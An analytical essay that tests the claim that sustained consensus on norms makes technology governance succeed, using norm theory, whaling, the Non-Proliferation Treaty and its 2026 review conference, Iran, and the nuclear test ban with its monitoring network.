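# International consensus on norms and the success or failure of technology governance

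## The claim, its terms and how a case can test it

International technology governance means deciding, across borders, what people may build, own, sell or use when a technology can do serious harm. Governments do most of it, through treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, on landmines, or on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists have done some of it by pausing their own experiments, engineers by writing technical standards, and firms by accepting or fighting limits on what they sell. No world police force enforces these arrangements. A state that breaks a treaty may face sanctions or contempt, and sometimes faces neither. Scholars have therefore long asked why some arrangements last and others fail. A common answer is that they depend on agreement, so a limit lasts for as long as those who could break it believe that they should not.

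Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, gave this answer a compact form. Vermeer is a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation, and he went through the histories of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering in search of lessons for governing AI. He drew three themes from them, the first of which is "sustained consensus on norms for the technology". (The other two concern the difficulty of governing things without physical form, such as software, and the need for governments and private bodies to work together.)

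He infers more than the word "theme" suggests. He argues that American controls on encryption worked at first because officials had persuaded academics to accept the norms behind them, and that the controls failed once that consensus was gone. A voluntary pause on gene-splicing experiments succeeded in the 1970s among a fairly small group of researchers with shared values, whereas a later call for a pause on editing human embryos divided scientists. In the nuclear case, he credits a consensus among governments that security interests should come first, and in the internet case, a culture of openness that developers wrote into the internet's standards.

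These four agreements are not much alike. The nuclear one was made between states, and on Vermeer's account it was largely about who should decide and for what reasons. The internet's engineers agreed on a way of working, which forbids very little. The encryption agreement was between an American intelligence agency and American academics, and concerned how far officials might review research. Only the geneticists agreed to refrain from doing something. A claim that covers all four agreements is so broad that it is hard to say what would contradict it.

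Vermeer chose the cases because influential people were already proposing their governance models for AI, and because varied cases allow for a wider range of lessons, not to test a cause. This is a sensible way to look for lessons but a poor way to find out what made governance succeed, because when cases differ in many respects at once, any of the differences may be the explanation. In his table of characteristics, encryption is the only one of the four technologies without physical assets that a government can control. It is also his clearest case of lost consensus and failed policy. We can't tell from this case alone whether the policy failed because people stopped agreeing with it or because code is easy to copy, in which case it would have failed even with broad support.

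Another problem is that Vermeer's definition of governance failure already includes a shared judgement. He counts as a failure an outcome "broadly considered to be adverse" that results from a breach of existing controls, which builds agreement into the definition before anyone has examined whether agreement prevents failure. He does say only that the histories illustrate his themes, and he ends by repeating Matthijs Maas's remark that half of history's lessons are wrong and nobody knows which half. The before-and-after comparisons, on encryption and genetics, are his most useful evidence because the field stays roughly the same while the agreement disappears. But other things changed too. By the time of embryo editing, more people had a stake, more money was involved, and scientists faced ethical questions that the earlier, narrowly technical discussion had mostly left aside.

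### Norms, regimes and three kinds of consensus

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report that political scientists generally define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, soldiers or doctors. Norms differ from other kinds of rule because they carry a sense of "ought". People who break a norm meet disapproval, and those who keep it may earn praise, unless the norm is so settled that no one imagines they might have done otherwise. A norm need not be good. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that slavery also rested on norms, since slaveholders and many others thought it proper.

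A norm is usually part of an international *regime*. Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, gave the standard definition of a regime in the early 1980s: the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge in a given area. Whaling is an example, and *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) tells its history. The principle is that whale stocks need conserving. The central norm, since a 1982 vote of the International Whaling Commission, is that nobody should hunt whales commercially. The rules exempt hunting for science and subsistence hunting by indigenous communities, and the commission's procedure requires three-quarters of the votes to change them. The commission kept meeting after its members stopped agreeing on the norm, so the survival of a regime's rules and procedures is weak evidence of consensus.

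The word *consensus* is more confusing than either of these because writers on governance use it to mean agreement that some conduct is wrong, agreement on the facts of a risk, or a voting procedure.

Agreement that conduct is wrong matters most for Vermeer's claim. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of immunity for medical staff in war, which few people now dispute. The opinions of actors able to engage in the conduct count most, because a country with no whaling fleet gives up nothing by condemning whaling.

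People can agree on how dangerous a technology is and still disagree about whether anyone must stop working on it, because agreement on a risk is agreement about facts and doesn't directly imply a duty. Vermeer notes that genetic engineering researchers broadly agreed that the technology carried real risks even when they disagreed about how to address them.

A *consensus rule* is a procedure under which a decision passes only if no member objects. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator, run under such a rule. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, recounts that in December 2021, after eight years of discussion, most nations favoured regulation, but governments barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. A few objectors can produce that result, so deadlock in such a forum is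 weak evidence that a norm lacks support. It is just as easy to mistake adoption by consensus for firm support, because letting a text pass is easier for a government than following it. In 2005 a UN summit adopted by consensus the *responsibility to protect*, the doctrine that a state must shield its people from atrocities and that other states should step in if it massively fails to do so. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann report that several governments retreated from their approval within months.

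### How a norm spreads and what wears it down

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. In the first, *emergence*, *norm entrepreneurs*, people with strong notions of proper conduct, try to persuade governments. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and afterwards helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from, and their ideas always have to compete with older notions of what is proper or of what a state's interests are.

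If they win over enough states, the norm reaches a *tipping point* and the second stage, the *cascade*, begins. Governments then adopt the norm largely because others have. They want to fit in and look legitimate abroad, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty countries to adopt women's suffrage, and none did so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. About forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including some where nobody at home was pressing for it. In the third stage, *internalisation*, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

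Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, and no less. They give more weight to *critical* states, those whose refusal would compromise the norm's purpose. The support of one critical state is worth more than that of many states with nothing to give up. They also admit that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would. Many norms never do. The three stages therefore describe norms that succeeded well enough, but they are a poor way to predict what will happen to a young one. The stages also explain little about what happens when a settled norm comes under attack.

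Some scholars had held that any public challenge weakens a norm at least somewhat, and others that argument over its meaning can give it legitimacy. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think that either may happen, depending on what the argument is about. In an *application dispute*, the parties accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a *validity dispute*, called "justificatory" in their 2013 paper, someone questions whether the norm should hold at all.

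Validity disputes do more damage, in their view. A norm can survive violations as long as people still call them violations. An application dispute does not change that, and it often makes the norm more precise, because no drafter can foresee every case. When a tropical storm struck Myanmar and the ruling junta refused foreign help, for example, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, called for invoking the responsibility to protect. Other governments rejected the idea, which made it clear that the norm does not generally extend to natural disasters. A validity dispute challenges the obligation itself. Once enough actors doubt the obligation, people no longer see breaches as violations, nobody objects to them, and the remaining actors have one less reason to comply.

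Opponents of the whaling ban moved from arguing over its exemptions to challenging the ban itself. For years the disputes concerned exemptions, and Japan in particular worked hard to argue that its hunting was scientific and therefore legal. During the 1990s, whaling states pointed out that some species were no longer in danger. Caribbean and African governments, several of them with no interest in whaling, defended the right of countries to use their own natural resources, and resentment grew toward Western environmentalists who seemed to be deciding what other people could eat. In 2006 the whaling states and their allies passed a resolution in the International Whaling Commission that disputed the ban, but they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

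Two cases are weak support for a general theory, especially since the responsibility to protect is an abstract moral duty and the whaling ban a fairly specific prohibition. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparative study, adds four more: the ban on torture, the duty to prosecute international crimes, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. It found much the same pattern. Norms were likely to weaken when challengers contested their core claims and to stay robust when challengers contested their application, unless the dispute over application became permanent. In the contemporary cases, disputes shifted towards the norms' validity because international institutions were perceived as procedurally unfair, while in the two historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered.

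The distinction is harder to apply than to state. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, concede that a government can present a fundamental challenge as a dispute over application, or gradually strip a norm of its substance. Applying the distinction therefore requires judging the speaker's aim, and two careful readers of the same speech may disagree.

### Measuring agreement apart from results

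Vermeer's claim links agreement to success, so testing it requires separate evidence of each. Suppose a historian infers that states agreed on a norm from the fact that none of them broke it, and then uses that agreement to explain why they complied. Her reasoning is circular, and no case could disprove her theory, because she would infer consensus whenever a regime succeeded and a lack of consensus whenever one failed.

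Finnemore and Sikkink avoid circular reasoning by treating the existence and strength of a norm separately from changes in behaviour. Their example is the American use of landmines in South Korea. American officials felt compelled to explain why the United States had to keep using the mines, which they would have had no reason to do without a norm against them. Someone who looked only at the continued use might have concluded that no norm applied.

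Evidence that actors agree on a norm comes from their votes and declarations, the excuses they give when they break it, and how others react. An official who denies the act or claims an exception concedes that the norm is valid, unlike one who calls the norm mistaken. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann suggest that an American breach of the ban on torture might even strengthen the ban, if the United States defended the breach as a valid exemption or other states condemned it.

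All of this evidence can mislead. Either side can recruit voters. Campaigners against whaling promoted the admission of non-whaling developing countries to the commission to get their majority in 1982, and Japan later used the same method to gain votes for whaling. Excuses may be insincere, although even an insincere excuse is a clue to what the speaker thinks the audience believes. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because people may leave a norm unmentioned when they take it for granted as well as when they don't care about it.

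Success has to be measured by conduct, such as whether anyone used the weapon, how many states possess it, how many tests they carried out, or how many tonnes of a chemical were released into the air. A weapon may go unused because nobody wants it, so these measures have to be compared with conduct in earlier years or with a reasonable guess at what would have happened without the norm.

Agreement and conduct may still be connected, even when the evidence for each is kept separate. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann warn that neither speech nor conduct alone gives a full picture of a norm's stability, and that constant violation will eventually destroy the belief that anyone is bound. Combining the two makes sense for judging a norm's stability, but it makes it impossible to test whether agreement brings about good conduct. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025),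 a survey of the field, shows how much such choices matter, because assessments of norm robustness vary widely with the concepts and theories behind them and often reach competing conclusions.

The claim can be tested if agreement and conduct are measured separately. The evidence would count against it if the actors able to break a norm kept affirming it and condemning breaches while many of them broke it, or if restraint lasted for decades after the agreement had ended. Agreement that appears only after conduct has changed cannot have caused the change.

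Even when agreement comes first and restraint follows, something else may explain both. Powerful states may have imposed the restraint on others, and Trager holds that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the powerful. Each party may have an interest in restraint whatever it thinks of the norm. The technology may be of little use, and Trager attributes the treaties on chemical and biological weapons partly to some powerful countries' belief that other weapons were more effective. Or verification may explain the restraint, because a state that can check on its rivals takes less risk by holding back.

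Several causes could explain the decline of commercial whaling. It had stopped by the end of the 1980s, when Norway was the only former whaling state still withholding its approval of the ban. Campaigners had changed many people's minds, but the United States had also threatened whaling nations with trade sanctions, and overhunting had already made most large-scale Antarctic whaling unprofitable. Later events help a little to separate these causes. Support for the ban weakened from the 1990s, and Norway and Iceland resumed commercial hunting, yet together they caught only 516 minke whales commercially in 2012. Japan also resumed commercial hunting after leaving the International Whaling Commission in 2019. In the intervening years, people in Norway and Japan ate less and less whale meat, and this fall in demand may well have spared more whales than the norm against whaling did.

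## Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that an American president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number to nine. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, expresses a common view when it credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, and the wider arrangements the treaty supports, with keeping the world from having 30 or 40 nuclear states.

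The gap between today's nine nuclear states and the 25 Kennedy warned of is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. Kennedy had a reason to stress the danger because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and some of the countries able to build a bomb may never have wanted one. The case is still valuable because historians have a long record of what governments agreed on, from more than fifty years of public argument about the treaty, and a separate, fairly good record of who built weapons.

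### The bargain of 1968

Under the treaty, the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states.

Non-nuclear members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-armed members promise not to supply them. The first promise is hard to trust because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Non-nuclear members must therefore accept *safeguards*, under which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, check each country's nuclear material against its declared accounts. In return, members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and can expect help with it. In Article VI, all parties also agree to negotiate in good faith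 towards nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race.

The bargain combines a norm of *non-possession*, under which countries without nuclear weapons should not get them, with a norm of *disarmament*, under which countries that have them should work towards giving them up. The treaty's drafters made non-possession precise and open to inspection, but gave disarmament no deadline and no inspectors. Many non-nuclear states complained about this from the start. The Argentines described the treaty as "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

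Even a breach of the duty of non-possession carries no automatic penalty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) explains that the IAEA can only inspect and report. If its 35-nation board believes that a state is breaking its obligations, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force. The five nuclear-weapon states, which are exempt from the duty, have the most power over enforcement because they are the Council's permanent members and can each veto its decisions.

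### How governments kept the agreement going

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet roughly every five years to review it, and by custom they adopt a final document by consensus. The 1995 meeting was the most important because the treaty's initial 25-year term was ending and members had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely. Non-nuclear states gave up their strongest means of pressure, the threat to let the treaty lapse, in exchange for firmer promises on disarmament and a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) describes how members then agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010.

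Exporting countries also added controls. In 1974 India, which had refused to join the treaty, exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they will sell and on what conditions. These controls make a bomb slower and more expensive to build, even for countries that reject the norm.

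Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, with its own nuclear weapons if necessary, so they had less need for an arsenal. In the 1970s it also pushed its allies South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons work, and both governments depended too heavily on American protection to refuse.

Robert Einhorn, a former American official who contributed to Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, groups the norm against proliferation with export controls, IAEA monitoring and the threat of sanctions. Most countries were subject to all of these at about the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The norm may also have made the others possible, since governments would have found it harder to justify sanctioning a country for something most states considered acceptable.

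### South Africa gives up its bombs and North Korea leaves

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. It was outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists it among the countries that worried governments before the treaty's 1985 review. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ended the programme and had the bombs dismantled. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk publicly disclosed in 1993 that the country had built the bombs. IAEA inspectors examined the records and concluded that the weapons were gone.

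De Klerk decided to disarm before South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so joining cannot have caused the decision. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government was preparing to negotiate an end to its own rule. But de Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation. The treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to prove that it had disarmed, and other governments accepted it in return. His motive resembles the wish to look legitimate abroad that Finnemore and Sikkink find behind many decisions to adopt a norm.

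North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, which the treaty allows on three months' warning if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving and claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

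*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That may be true even of North Korea, if one accepts that it left the treaty before it produced a weapon. But North Korea gained much of its expertise and material as a member. Inspectors noticed that something was wrong, but neither they nor the Security Council could stop it.

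North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) damaged the norm less than it might have. Other governments condemned the exit, the Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test, and Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, counts no further departures since 2003. Governments still called North Korea's conduct a violation, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think is necessary for a norm to survive.

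### Testing whether membership matters

Two histories are too few to show whether the treaty restrains its members in general. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) used statistics to compare countries over time and test whether those that had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, allowing for other influences such as a country's wealth and the threats it faced.

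The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to measure because countries choose whether to join. A government with no interest in a bomb gives up little by promising not to build one, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and kept the option of building one. Members could therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect. To deal with this, Fuhrmann and Lupu used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to make international commitments, then compared members with non-members of similar willingness. Countries that ratified the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that it had helped to curb proliferation.

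Their adjustment is clever, but it probably doesn't remove the whole problem. A government can readily sign treaties on trade, pollution and human rights while secretly planning to build a bomb, and its ratification record won't reveal the plan. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can isolate the treaty's effect at all, and notes that earlier studies reached varied results. Fuhrmann and Lupu list thirteen such studies in a table. The data are also thin. Few countries have ever tried to build a bomb, and almost every country is now a member of the treaty, so any comparison depends heavily on the treaty's early decades and a small number of unusual states.

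Even if the result is right, it only partly supports Vermeer's claim. The treaty's defenders draw partly on Fuhrmann and Lupu's work to explain its success. They say that membership gives states information about one another's activities, which makes cheating riskier, and that it changes the politics inside a country. A government that feared detection would hold back even if it didn't believe a bomb was wrong. The study is therefore better evidence that a treaty with inspectors works than that consensus on a norm does.

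### Three reviews without a final document

Supporters of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have feared for it before. *The NPT at 35* (Williams and Wolfsthal, 2005) described the treaty as "in crisis" shortly before its members failed to agree at the 2005 review conference. In 2010, delegates adopted a 64-point plan, and Elbahtimy (2026) recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the hall broke into applause. The next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all ended without an agreed final document, the first time in the treaty's history that three in a row had failed.

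In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, a goal that members had endorsed twenty years earlier. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its troops were occupying. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) describes these two meetings and the next one as each deadlocked over a single regional issue. If those issues were the only cause, the failures would be weak evidence about either norm, because the consensus rule lets one country block agreement.

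The meeting in New York in April and May 2026 ran into more than one problem. The immediate obstacle was a paragraph on Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States had bombed the year before. Citing diplomats, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the American delegation insisted on faulting Iran by name. Iran refused to accept this and complained that the drafters had removed a passage condemning the attacks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document to a decision, so no delegation had to block it in public.

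By then, successive drafts had shrunk from 13 pages to eight. Geo News (2026), carrying a report by the agency AFP, compared the last version with earlier ones:

- **Iran.** The first draft referred to Iran's "non-compliance" with its obligations. The last one, which Elbahtimy reproduces, expressed concern about non-compliance in general and named Iran only to say that it could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Even this stayed in brackets, the sign of continuing disagreement.
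- **North Korea.** The drafters took out all concern about its weapons programme and any mention of removing nuclear weapons from the Korean Peninsula. Flatoff and Kimball attribute the cut to apparent Russian objections, and it upset Japan and South Korea.
- **New START.** They also removed a direct call on the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to this treaty, the last one limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

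New START, which took effect in 2011 and let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russia had stopped the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although Wasil and colleagues note that both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. Chatham House points out that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. At the conference, Russia and China urged the United States to consider a Russian offer to respect the old limits for another year. American officials wanted talks that included China, but China's representative said his country had no interest in them.

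The five nuclear-weapon states agreed on little else in New York, but Flatoff and Kimball describe them as working together "to methodically eliminate" specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. Non-nuclear states had wanted urgent negotiations, but the last draft offered "constructive dialogue" that might help future discussions. Earlier drafts would also have required the five to present national reports on their arsenals at interactive sessions in every review cycle, which the last draft reduced to a single "private plenary". The majority won one argument, when the United States tried to remove support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

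### Iran inside the treaty

Iran has been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. Inspectors then found that Iran had violated its obligations, and the IAEA reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran at first kept to the deal, then gradually reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened.

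Israeli and US strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be running, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Since then, Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites or told the IAEA what became of its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the agency's board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

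A second war began on 28 February 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), it brought new strikes on nuclear sites, and Iran now refuses access to the damaged ones until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, says he can't confirm that Iran's activities are peaceful, but also that he sees no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities.

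As of late November 2026, Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 November its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran upholds its commitments under the treaty. Many Iranian politicians would like to leave. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) quotes Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, as saying that members were ready to pass a withdrawal law very quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. The Russian government, usually a partner of Iran, opposes withdrawal.

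Iranian politicians' disagreements about the treaty include both application and validity disputes. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that every member has 22 rights under the treaty and that Iran would demand them for as long as it stayed. This is an application dispute because it concerns what the treaty entitles Iran to. The hardline Paydari Front disputed the treaty's validity, attacking the division between nuclear haves and have-nots and saying that recent wars had shown that Iran needs the bomb.

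The case for Iran staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is mostly practical. Hossein Mousavian, a former diplomat, argues in Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* that leaving to build weapons would expose Iran to attack before it had a credible deterrent. He also thinks the taboo against calling for a bomb is breaking down, because politicians now do so openly, and one member of parliament demanded a nuclear test in September. The late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons provided a moral argument as well, but in October a senior member of parliament suggested that Khamenei's son and successor might revise the ruling.

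### Which part of the agreement has weakened

Agreement on disarmament has weakened most. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are the members that would have to give up weapons, and in 2026 they worked together to avoid commitments like those they had accepted in 2000 and 2010. None of them openly rejected the duty in Article VI, but they removed most of what would have made it concrete. Lesch and colleagues recognise this as one way of undermining a norm without denying it.

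Conduct has worsened too, although probably not because the agreement failed. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and, according to the Geo News report, 12,241 in January 2025. But Wan observes that reductions have stagnated over the past decade, and that all the nuclear-weapon states are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. This was happening before the five stripped down the 2026 draft. The most likely explanation is that hostility between the great powers both worsened their conduct and made them less willing to promise anything.

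The norm of non-possession has held up much better. The quarrel over Iran in New York was about how to apply the norm, and neither side claimed that Iran was free to build a bomb. No new country has acquired nuclear weapons since North Korea. There are signs of strain, however. Wan mentions non-nuclear states that rely more on these weapons for their security and are discussing new deterrence arrangements. The missing Iranian uranium is a different problem, because without inspections outsiders no longer know whether one of the most closely watched members is complying. Any judgment about states' conduct is therefore less certain than it would have been before June 2025.

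Many governments believe that the norms of non-proliferation and disarmament depend on each other. UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026) quotes a warning that it is "simply wrong" for the nuclear powers to assume that others will keep their obligations regardless of disarmament. Scheinman (2021) describes intense debate about this link, with some expecting new arms control treaties to influence whether countries seek nuclear weapons and others less sure. The record so far favours the doubters, as no member has left the treaty in the sixteen years since the last agreed document on disarmament. Iran may yet leave, but its hardliners now have a stronger argument for leaving than slow disarmament, because two nuclear-armed states bombed a member that had no nuclear weapons.

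Observers disagree, for similar reasons, about how much the lack of a final document matters. Elbahtimy calls the argument that the treaty can do without one "self-soothing". In his view, a treaty depends on political authority and its members' continued acceptance, and governments are weakening that authority by failing three times in a row to agree on the treaty's basic principles. Viet called the outcome disastrous. Andrei Belousov, who led the Russian delegation, said in RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) that it was no tragedy, because the treaty remains in force and every member had reaffirmed it. He had an interest in saying so, because his government had blocked the 2022 document and, according to Chatham House, joined China and Iran in stopping a modest procedural agreement in 2026. But *The NPT after New York* (2026), by the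 European Leadership Network, a security policy group with no such interest, also rejects the final document as the measure of success and finds that a very large share of the members remain committed.

The recovery after 2005 suggests that one failure to agree on a final document matters little, and the 2026 draft had so little substance that adopting it would have changed hardly anything. It would be more worrying if governments stopped objecting when a country acquires nuclear weapons. Russia and China voted for sanctions on North Korea in 2006. In 2026, Russia pressed to keep any mention of North Korea's weapons programme out of the draft, and the drafters gave way in the hope of reaching consensus.

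## The halt to nuclear test explosions

Governments test nuclear weapons mainly to find out whether a new design works. They have set off more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945. *Good news* (Lendon, 2026) attributes 1,030 of them to the United States, 715 to the Soviet Union, 210 to France, and 45 each to China and Britain. Protests over the effects on health and the environment led to a 1963 treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to end those tests too. It has never taken legal effect, yet North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

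The norm against nuclear proliferation was hard to separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. The norm against nuclear test explosions has existed without a treaty in force or any right to inspect a suspected test site.

### A treaty that nine states keep out of force

Diplomats negotiated the test ban in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that decides by consensus. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended without consensus on 9 August 1996. India had withheld its consent, partly because the text set no date for the nuclear powers to disarm. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, and the Assembly adopted it on 10 September.

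The negotiators had also written a rule much like consensus into the treaty itself. The treaty takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, or formally accepted it as binding. According to Kommersant, these are the countries that IAEA data showed had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them. The rule was meant to ensure that no state that mattered would be left out, but it lets any one of the 44 block the treaty from taking effect.

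By November 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, most recently Tonga. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states whose ratifications still stand.

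The 179 ratifications are weaker evidence of consensus than they look, because most come from countries that were never going to test nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers' declarations are better evidence. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) reports that in September 2016 the five permanent members of the Security Council jointly stated that a nuclear test explosion would "defeat the object or purpose of the treaty". Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its object or purpose, even before the treaty takes effect. However, this duty lapses once the state makes clear it does not intend to join. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so lawyers could argue over whether the United States is still bound.

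### Who has tested since 1996

Ten nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, counting all explosions at one site on one day as a single test. India and Pakistan each carried out two in 1998, and North Korea carried out six.

India exploded what it said were five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with what it said were six on 28 and 30 May. Neither country had signed the test-ban treaty, but the Security Council still unanimously condemned the tests and demanded that both countries stop. The United States and Japan, among others, cut off aid or loans. This reaction is fairly good evidence of a norm, because neither country had broken a treaty obligation by testing. The penalties did not last, though. The United States soon began to relax its sanctions and lifted most of what remained in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

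Both countries then moved towards the norm without accepting the treaty. India declared a voluntary moratorium and told the UN that it would not block the treaty from taking effect. Pakistan announced its own moratorium and later said that it would not be the first in the region to resume testing. Neither has tested for 28 years. India repeated its pledge in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members sell India civilian nuclear technology, and another test would put that trade at risk.

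North Korea tested in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and on 3 September 2017. The Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each test, with Russia and China voting in favour. Kommersant still described the 2017 explosion as the last test anywhere when it interviewed the head of the test-ban organisation in November 2026. According to Lendon, the gap since the 2017 test became the longest of the nuclear age in January 2026, when it passed the eight years and four months between Pakistan's last test and North Korea's first.

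### What the monitoring network can detect

The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, already runs most of the network that would monitor compliance with the ban. CTBTO (2026) lists 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Seismic stations record ground shaking, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

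The network detects underground tests mainly with seismic stations. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two masses of rock slide past each other, so explosions and earthquakes produce different mixtures of waves. Analysts can usually tell them apart if the signal is strong enough. The network's designers aimed to detect any explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT or more. Robert Floyd, the Australian scientist who heads the organisation, told Kommersant that the threshold is now about 500 tonnes, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

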